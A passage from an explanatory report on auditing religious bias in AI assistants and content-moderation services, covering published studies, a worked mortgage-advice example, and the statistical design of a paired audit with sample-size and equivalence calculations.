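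### Silence as a failure

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* comes from the same consortium as the study of advice on changing religion. Its researchers argue that leaving religion out can itself be a bias. They draw on the idea from media studies that a group missing from public conversation loses some of its social existence, and they say a secular answer is not automatically neutral. John Paul Kimes, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by Axios that AI "impoverishes rather than enriches humanity" when it actively excludes religious voices.

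To measure such omissions, the researchers asked 27 models 150 questions about grief, marriage, honesty, purpose and similar subjects. None of the questions mentioned religion. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each reply for any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders, and a single reference earned full credit. On average, the models mentioned religion in about 8% of replies.

The comparison came from a survey of 1,125 American adults. Each person read ten questions that might come up in conversation between two ordinary people and rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Axios reports that people expected religion in 59% of answers about grief and loss, while models mentioned it in 16%. The figures were 55% and 10% for family and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for ethics.

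The gap is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models, so the average over all 343 must be smaller. The typical rating was also around 3, which meant "maybe". And people were predicting what an answer would contain, not saying what they would want from an AI assistant.

The correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was only 0.26 across all 343 questions. This suggests that, besides mentioning religion less often than people expect, models also mention it on different occasions.

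Some of the examples are less persuasive. When a user asked what to do after a year of mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. The researchers present this reply as having no religious content, although their own rule gives credit for any mention of a religious leader. They also criticize a reply that gave the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years, because it omitted creation narratives. Many religious people would surely accept that number as a complete answer.

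This study never varies the user's identity, so it is not a paired audit. A model that ignored religion with every user would show no disparity but would still fail the study's test. However, leaving religion out could affect users unequally, because it suits people who did not want religion in the answers, while the survey's more religious participants expected more of it.

The researchers don't want assistants to assume that users are religious, and acknowledge that too much religion would feel like proselytizing. They suggest offering religious resources as one option or asking whether the user would like them. Some therapists take a similar approach, which is also a good way to mention faith-specific helplines in a crisis.

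### One mortgage question, three users

Suppose a user writes, "I've saved a 10% deposit for my first home. How should I finance the rest?" One version begins "I'm Muslim", another begins "I'm Christian", and a third doesn't mention religion. A useful reply to an observant Muslim would mention home finance without interest. In one common arrangement, the bank and the buyer purchase the house together, and the buyer pays rent on the bank's share while gradually buying that share.

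None of the studies tested this request, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from the principles that their researchers defend.

| What the replies do | Religion only on request | Adapt to the user's beliefs | Silence is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three users read only about ordinary mortgages | Fair | No disparity, but poor advice for a Muslim who avoids interest | No disparity, but a relevant religious concern is missing |
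| Only the Muslim also reads about interest-free finance | Bias, unless "I'm Muslim" counts as a request | Justified | Justified, but some undisclosed users needed it too |
| The Muslim reads only about interest-free finance | Bias | Bias, unless the user has said they avoid interest | Bias, because the reply imposes a religious rule |
| Only the Christian reads a Bible verse about stewardship | Bias | Hard to justify, because it serves no known need | Acceptable if optional and if other faiths get something comparable |
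| The Muslim gets vaguer advice about the same mortgage | Bias | Bias | Bias |

The last row is the easiest for an auditor because nobody defends it, while the second row causes the most trouble. Suppose an auditor sends 100 mortgage questions in each of the three versions and finds that the assistant mentions interest-free finance to 80 Muslims, 5 Christians and 5 undisclosed users. Someone who wants religion left out unless the user asks will report a disparity of 75 percentage points. Someone who wants assistants to adapt will worry about the 20 Muslims who were not told about this option. Someone who objects to assistants leaving it out will also count the 95 undisclosed users who were not told, a few of whom are Muslims who did not think to mention their religion.

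If the assistant mentions interest-free finance to more Muslim buyers, the second problem shrinks and the first grows. If it mentions it to every buyer, all three problems disappear from the count, though most buyers don't need the extra sentence. It can do this without bringing up religion by asking whether the buyer wants to avoid paying interest.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on how many users would benefit. Let *p* be the share of people sending a given message who avoid interest, *b* the benefit to them of reading about the alternative, and *c* the cost to everyone else of reading a sentence that doesn't concern them. Including the sentence does more good than harm if

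*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If the benefit is 50 times the downside, the sentence is worth including once *p* exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Among people who begin a mortgage question with "I'm Muslim", *p* is almost certainly higher.

Leaving out ordinary mortgages reverses the stakes. Buyers who avoid interest are spared one irrelevant sentence, but others may never hear about the loan they would have chosen. With the same 50-to-1 ratio, the omission is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. "I'm Muslim" is not nearly enough evidence for that, although "I don't pay interest" would be.

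What the assistant should tell a user who discloses nothing depends on how many buyers in the area avoid interest. If one in ten does, the sentence about avoiding interest belongs in every reply, including the reply to the Christian user. If one in a thousand does, the assistant can reasonably keep it for people who have given some sign that they need it. A paired audit will then find a disparity that is not bias.

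## Moderation: the speaker's religion and the target's religion

A moderation system estimates whether a post breaks a platform's rules, such as a ban on hate speech. An auditor can replace "Muslims" with "Christians" in the post "Muslims are taking over this town" to see whether the system treats the two targets alike. The auditor can also leave the post unchanged and vary the information the system receives about the author's religion. Most of the evidence concerns targets, as in the tests of requests that attack a religious group.

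A moderation system can over-moderate by removing harmless posts or under-moderate by leaving hateful ones up. Over-moderating posts about a target religion can also hurt speakers who belong to it, because people often mention their own religion. If a system treats the word "Muslim" as a warning sign, Muslims who write about their lives will lose more harmless posts than other people.

### How a word swap becomes a score

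*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using about five million queries. The services were Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Each service returns scores between 0 and 1 for categories such as hate or insult. The platform using the service chooses a threshold and decides what happens to posts that score above it.

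In one experiment, the researchers changed only the word for the group and subtracted one score from the other:

Gap = score with the majority group − score with the minority group

A negative gap means the service gave the minority version the higher hate score. The table shows the researchers' example, with scores averaged over the five services.

| Minority version | Score | Majority version | Score | Gap |
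|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Being Jewish is fun | 0.40 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | Being White is fun | 0.33 | +0.12 |
| Being Female is fun | 0.16 | Being Male is fun | 0.18 | +0.02 |

Whether a gap of 0.06 matters depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, a platform would remove the sentence about Muslims and keep the one about Christians, while at 0.5 it would keep both. But no platform uses the average of five services, and a mean gap of −0.06 could come from five services with the same small gap or from one with a gap of −0.30 and four with none.

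"Christian" is not a neutral baseline either. The Christian sentence scored twice as high as the one about being male, so mentioning any religion may raise the score. A placebo such as "Being left-handed is fun" would help show how much of the score comes from naming any group.

The full experiment used 1,514 short template sentences for Muslims and the same number for Jews, half of them toxic. Among the harmless sentences, Amazon's service showed the largest gaps against Muslims and Jews. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased across all groups. Amazon's gaps disappeared in the toxic sentences, probably because a sentence that already scores close to 1 has little room to rise.

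The researchers also swapped words in real posts from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that people had labelled for hate speech. This produced 4,140 pairs about Muslims, but 97% of the original posts were hateful, so only about 120 were harmless. The evidence on harmless talk about Muslims therefore comes mostly from templates that average five words. One of the swaps in the real posts replaced "arabic" with "christian", which changes ethnicity or language as well as religion.

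### Errors about Jews and Muslims

A swap shows whether a word raises the score, but not whether the service makes the right decision, so Hartmann and colleagues also compared the services' scores with labels from existing text collections. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments, HateXplain contains short and often explicit posts, and ToxiGen contains machine-written sentences whose hatred is usually implicit.

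The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) as a percentage. This is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. For each group, the researchers mixed texts about that group with an equal number drawn from the whole collection.

| Service | Civil Comments: Jews | Civil Comments: Muslims | HateXplain: Jews | HateXplain: Muslims | ToxiGen: Jews | ToxiGen: Muslims |
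|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91 | 89 | 83 | 88 | 77 | 75 |
| Google | 58 | 57 | 31 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| Microsoft | 67 | 63 | 78 | 78 | 64 | 61 |
| OpenAI | 77 | 74 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 85 |
| Perspective | 93 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 86 |

Most services did about equally well for Jews and Muslims, and the differences between services were far larger than those between the two groups. Perspective's high scores on Civil Comments warrant some caution, because Jigsaw produced both. The researchers did not include Christians as a group, so the table cannot show whether the services make more mistakes about Muslims than about Christians.

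AUC also doesn't distinguish over-moderation from under-moderation. The paper gives separate error rates for only a few combinations of service and religion. In the most extreme of these, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews. Only 200 of the sentences were hateful, so the service flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

How the researchers scored Google may explain much of this. They took the highest score among the categories they judged relevant, and their list for Google includes "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance" alongside "Toxic" and "Insult". If those categories counted, a harmless sentence about Judaism would score high just because it was about religion. The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Google's AUC was always lowest for Jews, Muslims and, where the collection covered them, disabled people. The words that contributed most to its false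 alarms included "mormon", "hindu" and "tax", which relate to religion and finance rather than hatred.

It would also explain why Google's service didn't show the large gap that Hartmann and colleagues expected when they swapped "Muslim" for "Christian". Both words would trigger a category for religion, so the swap would make little difference. If this is right, the Google figures reflect the setup of the audit more than any hostility towards Jews or Muslims.

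To find which words pushed harmless texts over the threshold in the other services, the researchers hid words in misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. For OpenAI, the five strongest contributors included "muslim" and "christians" in ToxiGen and "jews" in HateXplain. For Microsoft, they included "arabic" in HateXplain. The problem therefore isn't confined to minority religions, although the lists don't show how often each word caused an error.

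A likely cause is the training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained the researchers' identity words had a hate label. A system trained on similar data could learn to treat an identity word itself as evidence of hate.

Under-moderation is harder to break down by religion. Across all target groups, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless ToxiGen sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, and Amazon missed 51.9%. When the researchers read a sample of Amazon's misses, they attributed 15% of them to unfamiliar ways of naming the target, including slurs for Jews and Muslims. A service that relies on the usual word for a group can therefore wrongly flag ordinary posts about Muslims and still miss an attack that uses another word.

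All these results describe the services as they were in 2024. The companies can change the services at any time, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Perspective is being retired.

### When a new target changes the meaning

Word swaps in posts raise the same problem as swaps in toxic requests, since the same attack may harm one group more than another. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) gives the example of a text that calls a Muslim a terrorist because of their religion. Replacing "Muslim" with "Jew" leaves an insult that no longer repeats a familiar stereotype.

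Swapping one religion for another sometimes produces a sentence that makes no sense. One post in Hartmann and colleagues' data complained that Muslim immigration was harming Christians, and the swapped version complained that Christian immigration was harming Christians. Because the researchers knew about this problem, they relied heavily on short templates and analysed hateful and harmless sentences separately.

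*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) proposes an automatic filter for swaps used in training. GPT-2, an early language model, estimates how likely each version of a sentence is, word by word. The method keeps a swap only if

*P*(swapped sentence) ≥ *P*(original sentence).

A sentence about terrorism usually becomes less likely when another group replaces Muslims, so the filter tends to discard that pair.

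Filtering pairs by GPT-2's likelihood estimates makes sense when the aim is to avoid teaching a system that two different attacks are equivalent. It would work poorly for an audit, because the estimates contain the same associations that the auditor wants to detect. "Muslim leaders condemned the terrorist attack" is harmless, and so is the version about Christian leaders. GPT-2 might assign the Christian version a lower probability, and the filter would then remove a sentence that a biased system could easily misjudge. An auditor could keep every pair in which both versions are plainly harmless, since no stereotype about the target would justify removing either.

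### MIRAGE and its placeholder results

Moderation systems increasingly use general-purpose language models that follow written rules. In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) designed a test of how such models treat Muslims in moderation, lending, refugee claims and hiring. It has 1,200 prompts, each in a Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular version. Five answers to each version from each of six models give 180,000 replies.

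None of the figures in the paper's summary should count as evidence of bias, because the paper describes its numbers as placeholders and labels its charts "Illustrative results pending experimental replication". The workshop slides by Mohammad and Sheikh repeat the warning. The summary nevertheless states that simulated decisions differ by 9–22 percentage points between Muslims and others, that step-by-step reasoning strengthens violent associations by 12–34%, and that recent news about conflict strengthens them by 18–27%.

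The same applies to the results for moderation alone, where the paper gives a gap of 9–19 points. That range matches numbers listed in one of its tables as rates of violent text, a different outcome. The main text includes Mistral Large among the models, but parts of the appendix list Gemini 1.5 Pro instead. The paper describes a method for calculating confidence intervals but doesn't report any.

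A completed version of the design could fill a gap. The moderation task gives a model a post about somebody who made an offhand comment at a public meeting. Several people felt uncomfortable, nobody reported a specific threat, and the post has received 12 reports. The model must recommend removing the post, sending it for review or keeping it.

This task varies the religion of the person described in the post, and the post's author is unknown. Mohammad and Sheikh count stricter moderation in the Muslim version as a worse outcome for Muslims, but removing a complaint about a Muslim might protect that person. The results can't show unfair treatment without a clearer account of who gains and who loses.

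The proposed measure of the gap has a more serious flaw. For each matched pair, it takes the absolute difference between two decision scores, then averages these differences:

Δ = 100 × average of |*s*(Muslim) − *s*(other)|

Like the asymmetry score for advice on changing religion, this measure ignores direction, so chance alone keeps it above zero. Suppose keeping a post scores 0, review scores 0.5 and removal scores 1. An unbiased model that chooses between keeping and review by a coin toss will give different answers to the two versions half the time, so Δ will be 25 points. Averaging five answers to each version before comparing them reduces this to about 12 points, still within the paper's range for moderation.

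Some decisions here could realistically be close to random, because Mohammad and Sheikh deliberately wrote cases near the boundary between keeping and review. They promise a signed version of the measure, which would be the better headline figure. Precision could still be a problem, since only 200 of the 1,200 prompts involve decisions, and moderation has 50 of those if they are split equally among the four tasks.

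The measure for news compares violent text about Muslims after recent conflict news with violent text about Muslims after neutral news. As defined, it doesn't subtract the corresponding change for Christians. If conflict news raised the rate of violent text from 10% to 30% about Muslims and from 5% to 25% about Christians, the measure would show an increase of 20 points, even though the gap between the religions stayed at five points. The measure for step-by-step reasoning has the same problem.

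For the planned comparison of languages, translators put 400 prompts into Modern Standard Arabic and the Egyptian, Levantine and Maghrebi dialects. The paper's placeholder figures show more violence in every variety of Arabic than in English, with the largest increase in Egyptian. Even real figures of this kind would not show whether Arabic makes a model more hostile to Muslims in particular, unless the researchers also reported the rates for Christians in each variety and intervals for the differences.

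### Why the author's identity can matter

When swapping the target's religion, an auditor tries to find sentences whose meaning stays the same, but swapping the speaker's religion can change a sentence's meaning even when the wording is identical. Slurs are the clearest example, because members of an insulted group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with affection or pride.

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing slurs used against Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women. Members of these communities said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. Perspective's scores were closer to the answers that assumed an outside author, except with the slur against women. It seems to have scored most posts as though an outsider had written them.

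Community members agreed with one another about what a post meant only slightly more than expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.18 when they imagined an author from the group and 0.15 when they imagined an outsider. Only 21 members took part, recruited through networks for AI researchers, so they may not be typical. But the result makes it hard to treat any one member's judgement as the correct answer.

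Chance and Chang then used these posts to audit eight newer systems, four general-purpose models and four built for moderation. Agreement between the systems and the majority of community members ranged from slightly below chance to about 0.30 on a similar scale. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers intended it mainly for conversations with AI models rather than social media posts.

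About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the systems, because the community members had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt didn't include that context.

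Telling a model who wrote a text may not be enough to stop it from flagging harmless speech. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports only limited improvement when researchers gave five language models this information. The models still flagged many harmless uses of slurs by members of the group the slurs target.

None of these slurs concerns religion, but the same reasoning applies to some religious posts. "Only Muslims could arrive an hour late and blame the parking" is probably a friendly joke if a Muslim posts it about a family party, but it could be a sneer if a stranger posts it. A moderator who kept the Muslim's post and sent the stranger's for review would be using relevant information. The author's religion is irrelevant to a post such as "The council has closed the swimming pool again."

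### The missing test of authors' religion

No published experiment seems to change the stated religion of a post's author while keeping the text fixed, although a small one could have gone unnoticed. The closest is a test of ethnicity, *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024), which added introductions such as "The Indian person said", covering five ethnicities, to 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful. It measured how often four language models changed their decision about whether a sentence was hateful.

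GPT-4-turbo changed its decision for about 2% of the sentences, whichever ethnicity the introduction named. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, changed 24.0% of its decisions for an African-American speaker and 12.7% for a British one. Having an introduction cannot explain that difference, since only the named ethnicity varied. But any introduction turns a direct statement into a report of what somebody else said, which could explain many of the changes that all five ethnicities shared. A control introduction that named no ethnicity, such as "The person said", would have shown how many.

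Malik and colleagues also had a model rewrite the sentences in dialects, which changed GPT-4-turbo's decisions more often, in 8–11% of cases. But the rewrites also changed some of the content. In one example, a wish to shoot children became a suggestion that a "British bashing" would sort them out. In 372 cases, the rewriting model refused and returned an apology, which a classifier would presumably call harmless. Some of the changed decisions were therefore reasonable responses to different content. There is also the usual difficulty that dialect signals more than one thing.

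An auditor could state the author's religion in a short profile and leave the post unchanged. Muslim and Christian profiles would need the usual two controls, which are a no-disclosure baseline and a placebo. The posts should cover Muslims, Christians and unrelated subjects, so that the auditor can distinguish an assistant's leniency towards jokes about the author's own group from a general suspicion of Muslim authors.

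The table shows invented removal rates for such a test, in percent.

| Author | Posts about Muslims | Posts about Christians | Posts about neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 20 | 44 | 9 |
| Christian | 40 | 16 | 5 |

An auditor who used only posts about Muslims would conclude that the system favours Muslim authors over Christian authors by 20 percentage points. If the auditor used only posts about Christians, the system would appear to penalise Muslim authors by 28 points. Both figures mostly reflect leniency towards people who write about their own religion. The system removes 24 points fewer of each group's posts when they are about that group than when they are about the other.

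Across the first two columns, the average removal rate is 32% for Muslim authors and 28% for Christian authors. Muslim authors face the same four-point penalty in the last column, where the author's religion has no bearing on a post's meaning, so the penalty is bias. To decide whether the 24-point allowance is justified, people would have to judge each post with its author's profile in view.

The auditor would also have to keep the moderator's perspective constant. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) describes a setup in which the model must judge a text as an assigned persona would. As with refusals, a result obtained with a persona would not show how the model treats Muslim authors when it has no assigned persona.

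## Designing an audit of religious bias, with numbers

In this invented case, an auditor wants to know whether a general-purpose assistant serves some users worse because of their religion. Refusal is the main outcome because it is the easiest to count. The auditor also scores the content and tone of the replies.

### Two sets of requests

The main set consists of requests whose right answer is the same for everyone, such as how to get into a locked phone, what salary to ask for or how to word a noise complaint. The requests should range from plainly harmless to plainly unacceptable, but many should be borderline, because requests that the assistant always answers or always refuses can't show a gap in refusals.

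Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, required test questions to have a right answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute. This is a good rule for the main set. It excludes the rental deposit dispute, because a tenant who mentions being Muslim may be hinting at discrimination, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about the right answer.

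Requests like that go into a second, smaller set, where religion can be a legitimate reason for the reply to change. The auditor analyses the two sets separately, because sensible adaptation in the second could otherwise hide bias in the first or be mistaken for it.

For the main set, the auditor states in advance how large a reliable gap in refusals, useful content or tone must be to count as bias. Each request in the second set needs its own checklist, and people of the relevant faiths should review these checklists.

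| Request | What every user should get | What religion may justify adding | What would be bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to finance a first home | The cost of ordinary mortgages | Interest-free finance | Omitting ordinary mortgages for Muslims |
| How to eat after a diabetes diagnosis | Advice on meals and medicines | How to fast safely | Vaguer medical advice for one group |
| How to recover a rental deposit | Deadlines and the small-claims court | The law on housing discrimination | Doubting one group's account |

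An auditor who wrote these rules after reading the replies could find a reason to excuse or condemn almost any difference.

### Crossing religion with names

The auditor sends each request eight times, each with a different opening. Six openings state an identity (Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist or non-religious), one is a placebo disclosure such as "I'm a teacher", and one discloses nothing. The wording changes from request to request ("I'm a Muslim", "As a Muslim", "For context, I'm Muslim") but stays the same across the religious versions of a given request. A single wording is risky because a model may misread it, for example by taking "Christian" in "I'm Christian" as a name. The placebo also changes between requests, so that the results don't depend on how the assistant treats teachers.

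A stored note gives the user an English name (such as Emily Walsh), an Arab name (such as Nadia Haddad, which could belong to a Christian or a Muslim) or no name. Every opening appears with each of these three options, which makes 24 conditions.

| Stated identity | No name | English name | Arab name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Placebo | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Muslim | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Christian | 10 | 11 | 12 |
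| Jewish | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Hindu | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Buddhist | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Non-religious | 22 | 23 | 24 |

Condition 1 is the no-disclosure baseline. Comparing rows shows the effect of the stated religion, and comparing columns shows the effect of the ethnicity and anything else the names suggest. The auditor needs both kinds of cue because different cues for the same group often lead to different conclusions.

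Pashley and colleagues illustrate crossed designs with a small experiment on 96 Californian lawyers, who received e-mails from invented clients accused of drunk driving. The e-mails varied the client's apparent race, gender and income independently. Lawyers answered 18 of the 48 clients with white-sounding names and 9 of the 48 with black-sounding names. Half of each group had a high income, so a difference in stated income cannot explain the gap. The researchers also used the same 96 e-mails to estimate the effects of gender and income.

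Suppose the religious audit finds these refusal rates, in percent.

| | English name | Arab name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Muslim | 7.8 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Average | 7.4 | 8.4 | |

An auditor who compared only Emily the Christian with Nadia the Muslim would report a gap of 2.2 percentage points. Crossing names with religions splits that gap into 1.2 points for the stated religion and 1.0 for the name. Stating a Muslim identity also seems to disadvantage users with Arab names more (1.6 points) than users with English names (0.8). This comparison is much less precise, and confirming it would take roughly nine times as many requests as confirming the 1.2-point average, if chance affects the 1.6-point and 0.8-point gaps independently.

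Some combinations of name and religion are unusual. Few Arabs are Hindu or Buddhist, and a Muslim called Emily Walsh may look like a convert, so the auditor should check that the main results also hold in the column without names. Adding South Asian names would help with the Hindu comparison but require eight more conditions.

Before the main run, the auditor asks the assistant in separate conversations what it infers from each cue. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues made this check in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, using invented versions of real job applications. In most cases, the models identified the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time.

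### How many requests

The number of requests depends on the smallest gap worth detecting and on how often two versions of a request get different outcomes. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions* gives a formula that Connor published in 1987:

*n* = [(*z*₁ × √*d* + *z*₂ × √(*d* − *g*²)) / *g*]²

Here *d* is the share of discordant pairs, in which one user gets an answer and the other a refusal, and *g* is the gap between the two refusal rates. For a test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, *z*₂ is 0.84. With 4% discordant pairs and a gap of 1.2 points,

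*n* = [(1.96 × √0.04 + 0.84 × √(0.04 − 0.012²)) / 0.012]² ≈ 2,180.

The earlier example had the same rates, but its 1,000 requests were too few to detect the gap reliably. Halving the gap to 0.6 points would raise the required number of requests to about 8,700, and doubling the share of discordant pairs would raise it to about 4,400. The auditor can estimate that share from a pilot with a few hundred requests.

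Lachin (1992), in *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test*, compared several formulas and found Connor's fairly accurate and usually slightly cautious. The calculation assumes the auditor will analyse the discordant pairs with the standard McNemar test, and the exact coin-toss version needs more data. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version and recommend the "mid-*p*" version. This subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. For a split of 26 to 14, it lowers the p-value from 0.08 to 0.06.

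Six identities make 15 pairs, so the auditor has to correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest way is to divide the 5% level by 15, which raises *z*₁ to 2.94.

| Planned comparisons | Level for each | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.05 | 2,180 |
| Five groups, each with Christians | 0.01 | 3,240 |
| All 15 pairs | 0.0033 | 3,960 |

Correcting for all 15 pairs therefore increases the required sample by about 80%. The Holm correction is a little less strict, so an audit that uses it will usually detect slightly more than calculated here. Benjamini-Hochberg, a looser alternative, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditor reports. It suits a first search for problems better than a public accusation of bias.

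Whichever correction the auditor uses has to cover every planned comparison. The software package that *evalci* (2026) describes offers both methods and automatically corrects for all planned comparisons, so the auditor isn't tempted to correct only for the ones that look interesting.

### Repeated replies and clusters

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the random noise in a model's replies from real differences between requests. Collecting several replies to each request reduces only the noise.

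Suppose repeating an identical version produces different outcomes 3% of the time, so that three-quarters of the 4% discordance is noise. With *K* replies to each version, the variance of the measured gap is approximately

(0.0099 + 0.03 / *K*) / *n*.

The table shows what this means for testing all 15 pairs.

| Replies per version | Requests needed | Replies per religion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,960 | 3,960 |
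| 3 | 1,970 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 1,270 | 12,700 |
| No limit | 980 | |

Repeating each request reduces the number of requests needed but increases the total number of replies, so it makes sense when good requests are harder to produce than replies. The crossed design already supplies three replies per religion to each request, one for each kind of name. About 2,000 requests would be enough, or 48,000 replies across the 24 conditions, provided that the gap between religions on a given request doesn't depend much on the name.

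A model's temperature is the setting that controls how random its replies are. Miller advises against lowering it to remove noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. If an assistant refuses a request from Muslims 55% of the time and from Christians 45% of the time, at a temperature of zero it could refuse every Muslim and no Christian. If the rates are 45% and 35%, the gap could vanish.

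An auditor learns little about other requests by collecting extra replies to the same one. Those replies form a cluster, and counting each as independent evidence will usually overstate the precision of the results. Paraphrases cause the same problem. In one reading test that Miller analysed, about 9,600 questions concerned only 588 passages, and the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

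If the 2,000 requests were 400 situations in five wordings each, and results within a situation had a correlation of 0.3, the requests would provide only as much information as 2,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 910 independent ones. The auditor should write distinct situations where possible and otherwise treat each situation as the unit of analysis.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) show how severe this limit can be. Part of their audit used six medical cases, so the smallest p-value their test could produce was 2/64, or 0.031, however many times they repeated each case. No difference could have remained significant after their correction for seven comparisons, so they based their conclusions on 50 more cases.

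Replies that share a name also form a cluster. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models how much to invest in a start-up and varied the founder's name and university. In September 2025, one OpenAI model offered more to founders with French names than to founders with White American names. A year later, the difference had disappeared. This change was significant (p < 0.001) when Facchini treated each reply as independent. When the 36 names were the units of analysis, the p-value after correction was 0.13, because each group had only six names.

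The religious audit should therefore use perhaps 20 or 30 names of each kind. Using many names matters mainly for measuring the effect of ethnicity. Every name appears with every stated religion, so the peculiarities of a particular name largely cancel when the auditor compares religions. The audit also needs more ways of stating a person's religion than the three examples above.

### Claiming that no meaningful gap exists

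A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish equal treatment. The auditor needs an equivalence test for that. The test starts with a margin, the largest gap the auditor would call negligible. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin, the auditor can reject larger gaps in either direction. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

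With 2,000 requests and three replies per religion, the standard error of a gap is about 0.32 points. If the margin is 1.2 points in either direction, a measured gap of 0.3 has an interval that fits inside it, from −0.2 to 0.8. For a measured gap of 0.8, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.3 and extends past the margin. That gap also wouldn't be significant in the corrected test for a difference between religions, so the auditor would have to call the comparison inconclusive.

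The auditor needs no further correction to claim that all 15 gaps are negligible, because every pair has to pass. If one pair's true gap were too large, that pair would pass by luck at most 5% of the time.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm that statistics can't supply. With a margin of 1.2 percentage points, one group could lose an extra reply in every 83 requests, which matters little for recipes but more for medical questions. Young and Matthews allowed a difference of one point on a ten-point pain scale, half of what doctors consider an important change. They admitted this was generous and also reported tighter margins.

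In the first part of their study, no difference between patients remained significant after correction. For pain ratings, they could rule out differences larger than one point. For decisions about strong opioids, they couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, so the lack of a significant result there was weak reassurance.

### Scoring the replies

The auditor scores refusal, substance and tone separately, because one overall rating can hide a trade-off. A reply to a Hindu user might be warmer than a reply to a Jewish user but omit a useful option, and the two could still get the same overall score.

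For refusals, the judge model classifies each reply as a full answer, a partial answer or no answer. For substance, it marks which items on the request's checklist appear, whether the facts are correct and what figure is recommended. For tone, it rates warmth and counts hedges such as "you may wish to consider". The auditor compares these scores with those for both the placebo and the baseline.

A judge's errors cancel only if they affect both groups equally, a point Kaplan makes about comparing the same model before and after a change. If the judge mistakes 1% more of the replies to Muslims for refusals, those errors create a gap almost as large as the one the auditor is looking for.

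The best protection against bias in the judge is to hide the user's identity. The judge sees the request without the opening that identifies the user, and software replaces phrases such as "as a Muslim" in the reply with a neutral placeholder. This works well for refusals but less well for the second set of requests, where the judge has to know the user's religion to decide whether advice on fasting was appropriate. For these requests, the auditor can measure the judge's bias by showing it the same reply twice, labelled once as a reply to a Muslim and once as a reply to a Christian.

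A second judge from another company provides a further check. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study of judge models from different providers, reports that the ranking depends on which model does the judging.

People should also score some of the replies, again without knowing the user's identity. The raters should include members of all five religions and non-religious people, and each should read replies to users from every group. If Muslim raters find a reply condescending and others do not, the auditor should report the disagreement as well as the average score.

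A small human check can't rule out a small bias in the judge. Suppose the judge is wrong about 5% of replies in each group and people score 100 replies per group. The difference between the two measured error rates has a standard error of about three points, which is more than twice the gap under investigation. Checking discordant pairs is more useful, since only these produce the gap in refusals. If 4% of 2,000 pairs are discordant, people can read all 80. They should also read a random sample of the other pairs, in case the judge missed refusals there.

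### Testing the audit itself

An audit's design can itself create a disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, investigated this with 40,726 requests to five models. The models assessed job and loan applications, and patients in medical triage. The applications were identical except for names that signalled race and gender. The models rated them one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four together.

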